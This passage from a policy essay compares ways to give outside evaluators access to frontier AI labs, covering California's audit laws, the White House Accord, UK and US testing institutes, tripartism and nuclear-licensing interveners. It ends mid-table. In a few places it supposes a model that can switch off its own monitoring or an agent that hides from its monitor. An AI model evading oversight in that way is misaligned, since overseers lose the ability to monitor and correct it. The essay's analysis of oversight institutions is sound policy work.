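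SB 813 gives designated organisations no rights they can enforce against a lab. It explicitly does not require companies to hire one or undergo an audit as a condition of developing or operating AI in California, and it gives the organisations no access to a lab that declines. Each organisation must report yearly to the agency and the legislature on its methods, funding and governance, but need not report its findings about particular labs.

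An earlier version of the law gave labs a strong reason to volunteer for audits. If an approved private body had certified a model and someone sued its developer over an injury, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff showed otherwise. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in such a case but not conclusive. Dropping the presumption was probably wise, because a lenient auditor could have sold legal protection, but labs now have less reason to submit to an audit that no law requires.

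### The registry from 2029

The second law, AB 1405, regulates anyone who performs a "covered AI audit", meaning an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI company needs in order to comply with state law. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct such an audit in California without being on a public register. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), registered auditors must follow several rules on independence:

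- An auditor may not take on an audit if it has a financial, business or other relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. A reasonable fee for the audit doesn't count.
- It may not audit a system or control that it designed or ran for the company.
- Nobody may look for a job at the company while auditing it.
- A former employee who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit has to wait 12 months before working on it.

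An earlier draft barred auditors from taking a job at the company for a year after the audit. The final version lets them start negotiating for one as soon as the audit ends, which gives an auditor who hopes to work there a reason to be lenient during the audit. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's independence rules instead.

Under AB 1405, the auditor gives its report to the company it audited, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish the report or send it to the state. The report must describe any material gaps in the evidence or access the auditor had. The law protects an auditor's employees who report the auditor's misconduct, but it has no matching protection for an employee who reports a danger at the lab.

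The ban on unregistered audits could also apply to people it wasn't meant to cover. METR's measurements of what a model can do are not audits of internal controls, so METR could continue them without registering. But a university team that checks, uninvited, whether a lab has followed the framework it published under SB 53 would seem to be conducting a covered audit. The law defines an auditor as someone who assesses AI on behalf of a third party, which suggests that the team is exempt, yet the ban applies to any "person" who conducts a covered audit. The agency can adopt regulations, and it should use them to clarify that independent research doesn't require registration.

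The California Chamber of Commerce told legislators that an earlier draft of AB 1405 was "premature", according to Citizen Portal, a site that reports on public meetings. The Chamber argued that AI auditing lacks objective standards, so a register would lend respectability to auditors of uneven quality. At the same hearing, the head of the Transparency Coalition, which supported the bill, compared it to the audited accounts businesses already depend on.

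The Chamber had a point, since the final law requires auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available", which allows for the possibility that there may be none. However, the register doesn't open until 2029, a year after the agency must publish its criteria for verification organisations, so California has some time to work out what a good audit involves. Even without standards, the register would record who did the audits and let people report misconduct.

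### Other states

The Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426* only ordered a legislative commission to study whether verification organisations would be feasible and to report by 1 November 2026. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) therefore overstates Virginia's progress when it groups the state with California and Connecticut as having enacted such audit laws.

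Connecticut has gone further with a voluntary pilot programme. Fathom, which welcomed the law, says verification organisations will assess whether AI products meet safety standards set by the state. BABL AI, an audit firm, says the pilot starts on 1 July 2027. Fathom and BABL AI attribute the pilot to different bills, and both organisations would gain from a larger market for AI assessments. Because the pilot is voluntary, it gives evaluators no right to assess a lab that does not take part.

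California's SB 1119, signed the day after the two auditing laws, is stricter but narrower, requiring independent child-safety audits of companion chatbots. WilmerHale notes that a child who suffers actual harm from a violation, or a parent on the child's behalf, can sue. Legislators are therefore willing to combine mandatory audits with private lawsuits when the victims are easy to identify, but this law doesn't give auditors the right to sue.

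### The White House Accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The Free Press Journal's *Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026) lists its four layers as safety controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. Outside auditors or evaluators are supposed to assess whether a company's controls work, and an independent board committee oversees their findings and the company's response.

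The accord set no dates, but the companies agreed on some in early December after meeting the administration's AI task force, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance.

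The order is slightly odd, since each company will hire its auditor up to a month before it has the standards the auditor is meant to check. An auditor hired early could help make the standards precise enough to test, but after helping to write them, it may be reluctant to find them inadequate. The audits also have no completion deadline, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract on December 31 and receive no findings for a year.

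Each company chooses its own auditor, and the accord gives little guidance on the choice. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the accord doesn't define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments, and would probably benefit if the rules demanded accreditation, but the criticism is correct. Two companies could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. OpenAI has already linked its embedded evaluators to the accord, while another signatory could hire a consultancy for a week to look at a handful of controls.

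Another auditor, writing in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), also wants rules for the profession. The auditor is open about the commercial interest, arguing that a credible market protects careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Such rules would suit established audit firms but, depending on how the government wrote them, could exclude a non-profit like METR that has the technical skill but no accreditation.

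The accord's pledges are voluntary, or "morally binding" in the phrase the Free Press Journal reports, so a company that breaks them faces no penalty under the accord. Lying about them is riskier. Illinois's act takes effect in January 2027, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). After that, if a lab falsely announced that an outside auditor had approved its controls, the state could treat this as a misleading statement about how the lab manages catastrophic risk. A lab that admitted it had hired no auditor would not face this risk.

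The accord could still matter more than its legal status suggests. It includes Meta, which refused to sign the EU's code of practice, and it applies about a year before the first audits in Illinois. The White House is also considering whether to make the commitments binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026). If it does, the law may start from the practices that labs and auditors settle on this winter, including letting each lab choose its auditor.

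### Three proposals in Congress

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three federal proposals that go well beyond the accord. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, so the Illinois audits could continue.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a lab released an advanced model, which would give evaluators somewhere to report a finding while it could still affect the release. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside the labs and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others. Most of its measures would take 18 months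 to start.

Under all three, the government would hold the power to block a model. An independent evaluator who thought a release was too dangerous would have to persuade the regulator to block it, as in Europe. The evaluators whom the SAFE AI Act would place inside labs would work for the government, so METR and Transluce would not get the same access.

The table compares the instruments. "Absent" lists the most important things that an evaluator might want and would not get.

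| Instrument | Rights an evaluator holds | Duties on the lab | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) and RAISE Act (New York) | None to test or audit a lab | Publish and follow a safety framework; disclose how far outsiders were involved; report critical incidents | Any duty to use outside evaluators |
| Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Illinois) | For the auditor the lab hires, access to necessary materials from 2028 | The same, plus a yearly audit and a published, redacted report | A right to be chosen, to publish, to sue or to delay a release |
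| SB 813 (California) | To apply for designation | None | Any duty to be audited; access; publication of findings |
| AB 1405 (California) | To conduct covered audits, if registered, from 2029 | None | Access; publication; protection for reporting a danger at the lab |
| Connecticut pilot | To assess companies that volunteer, if the organisation is accepted | None unless the company takes part | A claim on companies that stay out |
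| White House Accord | None | Voluntary pledge to hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 and set internal standards by 31 January 2027 | A definition of independence; a date for finishing audits; a penalty |
| FRONTIER Act | None, as it is not law | None yet; the government could block dangerous models | Binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | None, as it is not law | None yet; labs would need approval before releasing advanced models | Legal force |
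| SAFE AI Act draft | None, as it is not law | None yet; labs would have to accept government evaluators and liability for some harms | Legal force |

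## Why not leave evaluation to governments?

Government inspectors are paid from taxes, so they don't have to keep a lab happy as an auditor it hires would. A legislature can also give inspectors the power to enter a lab, demand its records and fine it for refusing, much as the EU has done for the experts its Commission appoints. If the inspectors do badly, a minister has to answer for it and voters can eventually remove the government, whereas voters didn't elect independent evaluators such as METR and can't remove them.

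Inspectors can also hold security clearances. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argued that only governments can run national security evaluations, because the work requires very sensitive knowledge. A tester who doesn't know which steps in building a weapon are hard may not be able to tell whether a model's instructions would work.

Car safety shows how government evaluation can work. American government researchers crash cars into walls, publish the data and set national standards. The draft SAFE AI Act would move AI oversight partway towards this model by placing government evaluators inside labs. But the two best-known public institutes for testing AI have few of an inspector's powers.

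### Testing by agreement in Britain and America

Britain founded its AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2023. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release. AISI reports funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It pays less than private companies but has recruited leaders who used to run teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

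AISI can't compel a lab to share a model. The UK Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warns in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee early access, disclosure of incidents, or any action when AISI and a lab disagree about safety. AISI's access also depends on the US government. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) cites reports in *The Telegraph* that the White House blocked British officials from testing advanced American models, then reversed the ban.

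The British government may want stronger powers. In August, its AI minister defended voluntary testing but did not rule out a law, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). In October, the government proposed a clause in a cybersecurity bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms (Smith, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, 2026). On 18 November, the committee's report still listed the lack of statutory access as a gap. Even if Britain passed a law, it might struggle to enforce it, since most leading labs are based in the United States or China.

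The American counterpart, a unit of the Commerce Department, was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until 2026, when it was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on models that were still unreleased. Labs often give it versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards, and its agreements allow testing in classified facilities.

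This access also rests on agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, did not change that. It asked officials to design a voluntary framework under which a lab could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order says it authorises no mandatory licensing and creates no enforceable rights.

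Ten days or so later, the government acted much more forcefully. It imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing national security, and the company disabled both models for all customers (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*). By 1 July the government was ready to lift the controls (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026, *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*). The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, called the episode "chaotic". The American government can therefore take a model off the market within days, even though its own testing centre has to ask for permission to examine one.

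### The American centre loses its voice

In June 2026, Trump administration officials told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models while they implemented the executive order, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The directive came amid worries that advanced models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Some results should stay secret for that reason, but pausing all reports also hides harmless and reassuring results. Senator Ted Budd (2026) asked the White House to let the centre publish where possible, arguing that publishing findings helps other researchers and warns businesses about unsafe models.

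The centre also lacks money and stable leadership. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report of 8 November, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what AISI gets. Donors pledged METR around seven times the centre's annual budget in six months, though some of that may be for later years. The centre's director lost the job within days of being hired in April. The next, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months and gave no reason, according to Collins's *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned* (2026). In November, the centre still had no permanent head and was still not publishing.

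The Associated Press also reported, citing two anonymous former government officials, that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its offices. The sourcing is fairly thin, but an earlier report is consistent with the claim. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reported on 12 October that three senior officials from the centre would move and report to Michael Kratsios, the White House's science policy director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the move to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department.

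Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might soften the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen, though the critics did not point to any altered findings. With nothing published since June, outsiders would have little chance of noticing such changes.

### Capture by a government

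Evaluators can come to serve a government's interests as easily as a company's. Suppose a defence ministry relies on a model, and an inspector finds that the model can switch off its own monitoring. The ministry may sincerely believe that publishing the finding would help an enemy, but publication would also embarrass the ministry. The inspector could lose a promotion or a security clearance for insisting on it.

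A government can also want a model to do badly in an evaluation. The Trump administration was in a bitter dispute with Anthropic for much of 2026. It had designated the company a supply-chain risk after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for all lawful purposes. A damaging government evaluation of an Anthropic model would have helped the administration in that dispute, so readers would have had reason to question it even if every test was sound. The dispute also affected other officials. Parts of the National Security Agency lost access to Mythos 5 after the White House imposed limits, according to *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

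Governments can mislead readers by choosing which results to publish. Budd praised the centre for publicising security flaws in models from the Chinese lab DeepSeek. If the centre resumed publishing but released only its tests of Chinese models, readers would get a false picture of how the two countries' models compare, even if each report were accurate.

Private evaluators who work for a government face the same pressure. If officials decide whether to renew the contract, they have the same power over the evaluator as a lab that decides whether to invite it back.

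### Leicht's case for sending in outsiders

Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, argued in September 2026 that the US government should get third-party evaluators into labs instead of doing the work itself. The evaluators would investigate incidents, and a few would stay at each lab permanently to read internal messages, examine logs and question executives. For much the same reasons as Apollo, Leicht wants them to watch the company's decisions, such as how it sets up a training run, as well as its models.

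Leicht thinks the government lacks the expertise for evaluation. Given the centre's budget and turnover, that seems right for the United States at present. But it isn't true of governments in general, as AISI has shown, and Congress could pay for a better American centre. There are also few outside evaluators. Leicht considers METR the closest to being able to do the whole job, with Apollo making progress towards it. Neither can replace officials who know classified facts about weapons.

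Evaluators outside the government would also survive fights between agencies over AI policy. If one department builds up a team and another wins control, the team may be wasted, while an outside organisation can work for whoever wins. The centre's experience supports this, since some officials thought the June order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing. However, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials consider the existing outside evaluators too close to the top labs, and that critics have singled out METR staff for ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI catastrophe.

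The argument about working relationships is weaker. Leicht expects lab employees to talk to evaluators they know and to say less to government agents. Labs do share unreleased models with both public institutes, but sharing a model is easier than speaking frankly about one's manager, so Leicht may well be right that employees would be less open with the government. However, under this plan outside evaluators such as METR could report directly to someone in government with the power to intervene, and employees who knew that might say less to them too.

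Leicht's last reason is that having officials inside private companies every day would be too intrusive, while outsiders put some distance between the state and the labs. This is a good reason if evaluators can withhold some of their findings from the government. In Leicht's version, officials can ask them for information whenever they like, so the distance is rather small. A law could increase it by letting evaluators pass on only evidence of serious danger or lawbreaking.

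Leicht accepts that evaluators who know the labs well may go easy on them, but thinks the problem is worse now, while labs can decide whether to be evaluated at all. A mandate would let evaluators be tougher but would not remove friendships and shared assumptions, so Leicht concludes that the government must oversee the evaluators and will still need some expertise of its own. Outside evaluators can therefore reduce the need for a competent public body but not eliminate it.

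### Access by phone call

Leicht would prefer a law but doubts that Congress will pass one soon. In the meantime, the White House would tell the labs what it wanted. After an incident, Cairncross might call Sam Altman and tell him to let in the team that investigated the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI would probably agree, because fighting the administration could endanger its stock market listing. Leicht admits that this way of governing is "not precisely constitutional" and swaps one objectionable concentration of power for another, but still considers it "a decent trade".

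Governments could probably get investigators into a lab within days, and could have got METR the Hugging Face evidence that OpenAI withheld. But evaluators would keep their access only as long as officials wanted them to. The White House took away British testers' access and soon gave it back, and it silenced its own testing centre with a directive. An evaluator who embarrassed the administration could lose access the same way and would have no legal claim to it. Leicht suggests making the arrangement more durable through memoranda, then contracts or an industry standards body, and eventually a statute, which is the only one of these steps that would give evaluators formal standing.

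### Should the labs police themselves?

Curi reports that the White House favours letting the industry find ways to police itself. One official argued that the companies have the most expertise, should agree among themselves on what they want, and can slow down their own models if they think the situation is so dire.

The official is right about expertise, and any evaluator will need help from a lab's own staff. But a lab that slows down alone may lose customers to one that doesn't, and the official also complained that the companies "haven't agreed on anything". The administration has not said how it will monitor whether companies keep their promises in the September accord. Outsiders also struggled to judge the government's voluntary testing framework because it was secret. More than two dozen groups from the left and right asked the White House to release it, according to *Left-right coalition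 seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026).

A more serious objection is that private evaluators have no democratic authority. The British committee says that decisions about which risks society should accept must ultimately rest with a government accountable to Parliament. The committee lists the lack of independent verification of labs' safety claims as another gap, and its principle wasn't aimed at private evaluators, but it does limit what they should be able to do. Evaluators don't need democratic authority to answer factual questions, such as whether an AI agent can hide from its monitor, but whether the public should live with that risk in exchange for a better product is a political question.

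Priorities and results are not completely separate, because evaluators choose what to look for. A team worried about catastrophe may never check for discrimination. A public authority could set a list of questions that every evaluation must answer and leave evaluators free to add their own. This would give elected politicians a say over priorities but not over results.

### Three arrangements compared

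The table compares inspection by government alone, by third parties that a government commissions, and by third parties with their own legal rights. It assumes government inspectors have statutory powers, which AISI and the American centre lack.

| Possible failure | Government only | Third parties commissioned by government | Third parties with their own rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lab refuses access | Guards against it | Guards against it while officials keep insisting, or if a law backs them | Guards against it if a regulator or court enforces the right |
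| A lab picks a lenient evaluator | Guards against it | Guards against it if officials choose | Depends on who assigns evaluators |
| The government buries a finding | No protection | Little, unless the contract protects publication | Guards against it, except for classified material |
| Public bodies lack skilled staff | No protection | Guards against it, if officials can still judge the work | Guards against it, if enough evaluators exist |
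| The test needs classified knowledge | Guards against it | Only if the evaluators have clearance | Little protection |
| One agency loses a political fight | No protection | Some, if another agency takes over the contract | Guards against it |
| The evaluator is careless or biased | Ministers answer to the legislature | The government can end the contract | Only if someone can review its work and withdraw its accreditation |

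An inspector might find that a model used by the defence ministry can switch off its own monitoring. A government inspectorate could then demand the lab's records and perhaps order a repair, but the ministry could keep the finding from the model's other customers. A commissioned evaluator could do much the same work, but its contract would probably also let the ministry withhold the finding. An evaluator with its own right to publish could warn those customers. However, it could not test what the model does on the ministry's classified systems, and if it had misunderstood the monitoring, it would alarm people for no reason.

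Government inspectors are therefore the better choice for weapons and other classified subjects, and for issuing orders that a lab must obey. Third parties with legal rights are better placed to report things that both the lab and the government would like to keep quiet. A country could have both, and each could check the other's work. Commissioned evaluators suit a government that needs an investigation next week and has no staff to do it. Their contract should protect their right to publish and run long enough that one unwelcome report doesn't lose them the next job.

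## Should evaluators be able to delay or block a release?

An evaluator with a right to publish can warn people about a dangerous model, but the lab can still release it. To affect the release itself, the evaluator needs a right to object. The best-known theory of why outsiders should have that kind of power is "tripartism", from *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992). Under this proposal, a public-interest group joins the regulator and the company in the enforcement process. The group gets all the information the regulator has, takes part in negotiations between the other two, and has the same power as the regulator to sue or prosecute.

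Workplace safety is their simplest example. An elected union representative tours the factory with the government inspector, attends the meeting afterwards and receives the report. If the inspector won't shut down a dangerous machine, the representative can take enforcement action instead. When they wrote, most Australian states had recently reformed their laws roughly along these lines.

### The enforcement game

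Ayres and Braithwaite start from a game devised by the political scientist John Scholz. A company that emits sulphur can comply with the purpose of the rules or evade them, and the regulator can overlook technical breaches or enforce every rule strictly. The table shows the sulphur removed each year and the cost to the company.

| | Regulator is flexible | Regulator is strict |
|---|---|---|
| Company complies | 100 tons, $2 million | 125 tons, $4 million |
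| Company evades | 50 tons, $1 million | 75 tons, $3 million |

If they play only once, the company saves $1 million by evading and the regulator removes 25 more tons by being strict, whatever the other does. They end up with 75 tons removed at a cost of $3 million, although both would have preferred 100 tons for $2 million. If they expect to deal with each other for years, they can reach the better result through tit for tat, in which each side cooperates as long as the other does, retaliates when the other stops, and forgives once the other cooperates again.

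But a regulator that works with the same company for years may start to care about the company's interests. Each side scores its four outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). If the company evades, strictness gives each side 2 points, while flexibility gives the regulator 1 and the company 4. A regulator that cares only about pollution will then be strict. One that gives the company's score a third of the weight in its decision is indifferent, because two-thirds of 1 plus a third of 4 is also 2. If it gives the company's score more weight than that, it lets the company evade.

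Some sympathy for the company is useful, though. A regulator that cares nothing for a compliant company will be tempted to enforce every technicality, because it gains 1 point by doing so, while the company loses 2. With these payoffs, that temptation also disappears once the regulator gives the company's interests more than a third of the weight. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore distinguish harmful capture, which lets companies cheat, from "efficient" capture, which makes a regulator reasonable, but a company that could get either would choose the harmful kind.

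Harmful capture becomes more expensive when third parties can also enforce the rules. If five groups can each take the company to court, it has to win over all five as well as the regulator. If all six are equally easy to persuade, this costs six times as much as winning over the regulator alone, while the company gains no more from cheating than before. Some campaigners also can't be won over at any price.

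For the same reason, one group can wreck useful cooperation. Suppose the company has invented a cheap way to remove 100 tons, and the regulator has agreed not to enforce the rule requiring a scrubber. If a group sues to enforce it, the company's costs double, and it has little reason to invent anything next time.

Ayres and Braithwaite think groups behave like this mostly when they are shut out. A group that can't tell whether a company is complying will always prefer strict enforcement, because it gets a better result that way whether or not the company is complying. Its leaders may also seek public fights because they have no practical results to show their members. Groups should become more cooperative if they are given information and a place in the discussions. This is a reason to give AI evaluators a right to see a lab's records before giving them a right to object, since otherwise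 they can't distinguish a lab that has quietly fixed a fault from one that has ignored it.

The evidence for this is thin, and Ayres and Braithwaite call their case "purely theoretical". They cite a 1988 study of American workplace safety committees, which found that workers and managers agreed on most problems and that workers tended to give way when they disagreed. That suggests giving way too easily is a bigger danger than objecting too often. But Scholz found that enforcement was less effective in states where workers filed more complaints, although poor enforcement may have caused the complaints.

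### Who guards the third player?

A group with power over a company can itself be bought off or stray from its purpose, and so can any guardian appointed to watch it. Ayres and Braithwaite propose making the position contestable, so that rival groups can compete for the seat and members can replace leaders who betray them. Most members will ignore the details most of the time, but the threat of replacement is credible only if enough of them can see what their representatives agreed to.

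This doesn't fit AI evaluation well. Few organisations could take METR's place, and a non-profit funded by donations has no large membership to vote out its leaders. Much of the evidence is also secret, so rivals can't check whether an evaluator was right to object or to stay silent. Similar problems arise outside AI. Seifter (2019) argues that the usual justifications for public participation in American agencies hold only if interest groups represent their members, or at least disclose whom they represent and how.

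Companies can also use rights that were meant for their critics. Durkee's *International Lobbying Law* describes how rules that gave groups like Amnesty International special access to international officials now also serve trade associations such as the World Coal Association. A lab could likewise fund a friendly evaluator to object to a rival's model. *Self‐interest and responsive regulation* criticizes Ayres and Braithwaite's book for not taking such influences seriously enough. Contestability therefore needs help from a regulator, which could require objectors to disclose their funding and let a second evaluator with the same security clearance review their evidence.

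### What objections did to nuclear licensing

American reactor licensing provides the best data on what happens when outsiders can object to a dangerous technology before it is used. These outsiders, called "interveners", can ask the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for a hearing, but they must pass two tests.

People who want to intervene in a reactor licensing case first need standing, meaning that the licence may affect their interests. For most reactor licences, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) presumes that anyone living within 50 miles has standing, according to the NRC's *The History of Nuclear Regulatory Commission Standing and Contention Admissibility Standards*. It can also admit people without standing if they could contribute something useful. Interveners also need at least one admissible "contention", or specific objection. The commission tightened the test for contentions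 in the years after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, and an intervener must now offer alleged facts or expert opinion and show a genuine dispute with the applicant.

Hearing boards reject many of the issues raised at this stage. Cohen's *Innovation and Atomic Energy* recounts that one group raised 223 issues about the McGuire plant in the early 1970s, and the board admitted about a dozen. Another board admitted none of the contentions that environmental groups filed against a storage facility for spent nuclear fuel in New Mexico, and a federal appeals court upheld that decision in 2024.

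Most objections that got a hearing failed too. Benson (2022), in *Splitting the Uranium Triangle*, reports Cohen's figures for construction permits in the 1960s and 1970s. Boards rejected or set aside 89 of 103 objections about substance and upheld only four major ones. They rejected or set aside a smaller share of objections about procedure, 21 of 40.

Even so, some objections went with long delays. Cohen compared cases from the same year and found that:

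- objections about preventing or containing accidents went with an extra 11.2 months
- objections about quality assurance, evacuation plans or plant security went with 7.1 months
- objections about environmental review went with 6.4 months, although this estimate is imprecise
- objections about procedure made no detectable difference.

Cohen concluded that the delays came mainly from the commission's own staff working through real uncertainties about safety, and that interveners who tried to stall with legal manoeuvres mostly failed. Other observers quoted in the NRC's history put more of the blame on interveners and the hearings. The comparison doesn't show who is right, because a plant with a hard safety problem would probably attract more objections and take longer to review even without them.

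Benson found that reactors with longer reviews later had fewer low-level safety incidents. A review 1 per cent longer was associated with about 0.4 per cent fewer reported incidents a month. Benson also found that a licence took about 9 per cent longer when a state government's participation was one standard deviation higher. Benson acknowledges that both results are correlations. The second also concerns states, which have more money and authority than a campaign group.

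The claim that interveners spot dangers that officials miss rests mostly on anecdote. An appeal board in the 1970s said interveners had been the first to raise many of the substantial safety and environmental issues in licensing cases, but gave no count. Interveners were often short of money, since a full case cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. One group without proper legal help lost its chance to present evidence on radiation because it misunderstood how to submit journal articles.

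The commission's final rule of October 2026 is meant to speed up hearings without abolishing them. The target is about a year for most contested hearings and about six months for the simplest, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). Hearings will start as soon as a board admits a contention, instead of waiting for the staff to finish their technical review. The proposal, NRC's *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* (2026), also set a cut-off date after which only critical new issues could be admitted. The law firm Pillsbury noted that the proposal left the tests for admitting contentions largely unchanged.

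Six months is still far too long for an AI model that its maker might replace within that time. But an AI regulator could copy the early start and the cut-off date. It should also hold a hearing only if someone objects. *Rethinking Uncontested Mandatory Hearings at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, by the Breakthrough Institute, which campaigns for faster licensing, cites an uncontested hearing that the commission expected its staff to spend about 1,500 hours preparing for, on top of 18,000 for the review.

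### Paid interveners, super-complaints and environmental review

California addresses the shortage of money by letting the state's Public Utilities Commission order a utility to pay a consumer group's reasonable costs for lawyers and experts. The group must have made a "substantial contribution" to a commission decision and must show that taking part would otherwise cause it significant financial hardship. The utility recovers the money from its customers.

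The group gets no money if the commission decides that its work added nothing, which discourages frivolous cases. But the group has to finance the work until the commission rules, so the scheme suits established groups better than new ones. The commission also both hears the criticism and decides what it was worth. An award shows that the commission found the group's work useful, but not how much it improved the decision.

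Britain's super-complaints give selected groups a right to an answer. Under the Enterprise Act 2002, a consumer body designated by the government can complain to the competition authority that some feature of a market appears to be significantly harming consumers. The authority must publish a reasoned response within 90 days, even if it decides to do nothing.

Some super-complaints preceded large changes. Citizens Advice, a charity, complained in 2005 about insurance that lenders sold alongside loans, and regulators later restricted how lenders could sell it. In 2018 it complained that companies charged loyal customers more than new ones. The financial regulator banned the practice in home and motor insurance from January 2022, more than three years later. These successes show that a deadline for answering a complaint does little to speed up the remedy, though we can't tell from them whether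 regulators would have acted anyway.

The Aarhus Convention, a 1998 treaty on environmental rights, allows a wider range of people and groups to object. It requires its members, most of them European, to let the public challenge certain environmental decisions in court. Recognised environmental groups need not show that the decision would harm the group itself. The procedures must be timely and not prohibitively expensive.

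The EU applies a version of this to its own institutions. An environmental group that has existed for more than two years can ask an institution to review certain decisions, generally within eight weeks, and can go to court if the answer is unsatisfactory. The request doesn't suspend the decision. Until a reform in 2021, the procedure covered only a narrow class of decisions, and institutions rejected many requests as inadmissible. The most useful part for AI is the eligibility test, which is based on a group's purpose and record rather than on how the decision would injure it.

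### What American law would allow

An American evaluator who wanted a federal court to stop a release would first have to meet the Constitution's standing requirements. In a 1992 case that the NRC quotes, the Supreme Court said that a plaintiff needs a concrete injury that is "actual or imminent", that the defendant caused, and that a court could probably remedy. An evaluator who fears that a model could help terrorists has no such injury, because the danger is uncertain and threatens the evaluator no more than anyone else.

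The cost of testing the model probably wouldn't count as an injury. In 2024, the Court rejected medical associations' challenge to the approval of an abortion drug. The associations argued that they had spent money studying and publicising the drug's risks, but the Court held that an organisation can't gain standing by spending money this way.

Evaluators would have a better chance if they sued for information. In 1998, the Court let voters sue over political spending records that they said the law entitled them to see. If a statute gave an evaluator a right to a lab's test results and the lab refused to share them, the refusal itself might count as the injury needed to sue, although later cases have made this argument harder. The Roosevelt Institute's *Solving Standing's Corporate Bias* (2021) advises regulators to tie disclosure duties closely to the rules they support, so that groups can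 defend the whole rule in court. It also suggests requiring officials to consult specific kinds of groups. But a court that finds a right to records may only order the lab to hand them over and let the release go ahead.

Congress could avoid much of the standing problem by having evaluators take their objections to a regulator instead of a court. Federal agencies don't have to apply the courts' standing test in their own hearings, which is why the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can presume standing for people within 50 miles of a reactor. An evaluator could take part in the agency's decision without showing an injury, but would need standing to challenge that decision in federal court. State courts have their own standing rules, and some are less strict.

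The Constitution also limits how much government power a private body can hold. In 1928, the Supreme Court struck down a Seattle ordinance that let neighbours block a home for elderly poor people by withholding consent. The neighbours owed no duty to the public, and nobody could review their refusal. In 1936, the Court rejected a law that let miners and large coal producers set wages and hours for the rest of the industry. An evaluator's veto over a private company's product would look similar enough to raise the same concern.

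Courts allow private bodies more power if officials supervise them. In 1940, the Court accepted a later coal law under which producers proposed prices and a government commission set them. In 2025, it upheld a telephone subsidy partly because the private company that helps run the subsidy only advises the government. The timing of that supervision also matters. In 2024, a federal appeals court temporarily barred the private body that polices American stockbrokers from expelling a firm before the government had reviewed the expulsion.

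In federal contracting, a private filing can trigger a pause. If a company that loses a bid for a contract protests to the Government Accountability Office in time, the protest automatically suspends the contract, normally until the office rules. The office must rule within 100 days, and the purchasing agency can override the suspension for urgent reasons. But such a suspension delays the government's own purchase. A law that let an evaluator pause a private company's release would be safer if an official had to approve each pause, even if the official had only a day to decide.

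### From comment to veto

Evaluators' right to object to an AI release could take any of the five forms, from a comment to a veto. The suggested time limits in the table are short because releasing a model takes much less time than licensing a reactor.

| Right | Delay to the release | Likely abuse | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment | None | The lab ignores it | A standard form and a named recipient |
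| Comment with a required answer | None if the evaluator files early | Evaluators send hundreds of questions; the lab replies with boilerplate | A cap on questions; an answer within three days, signed by an executive |
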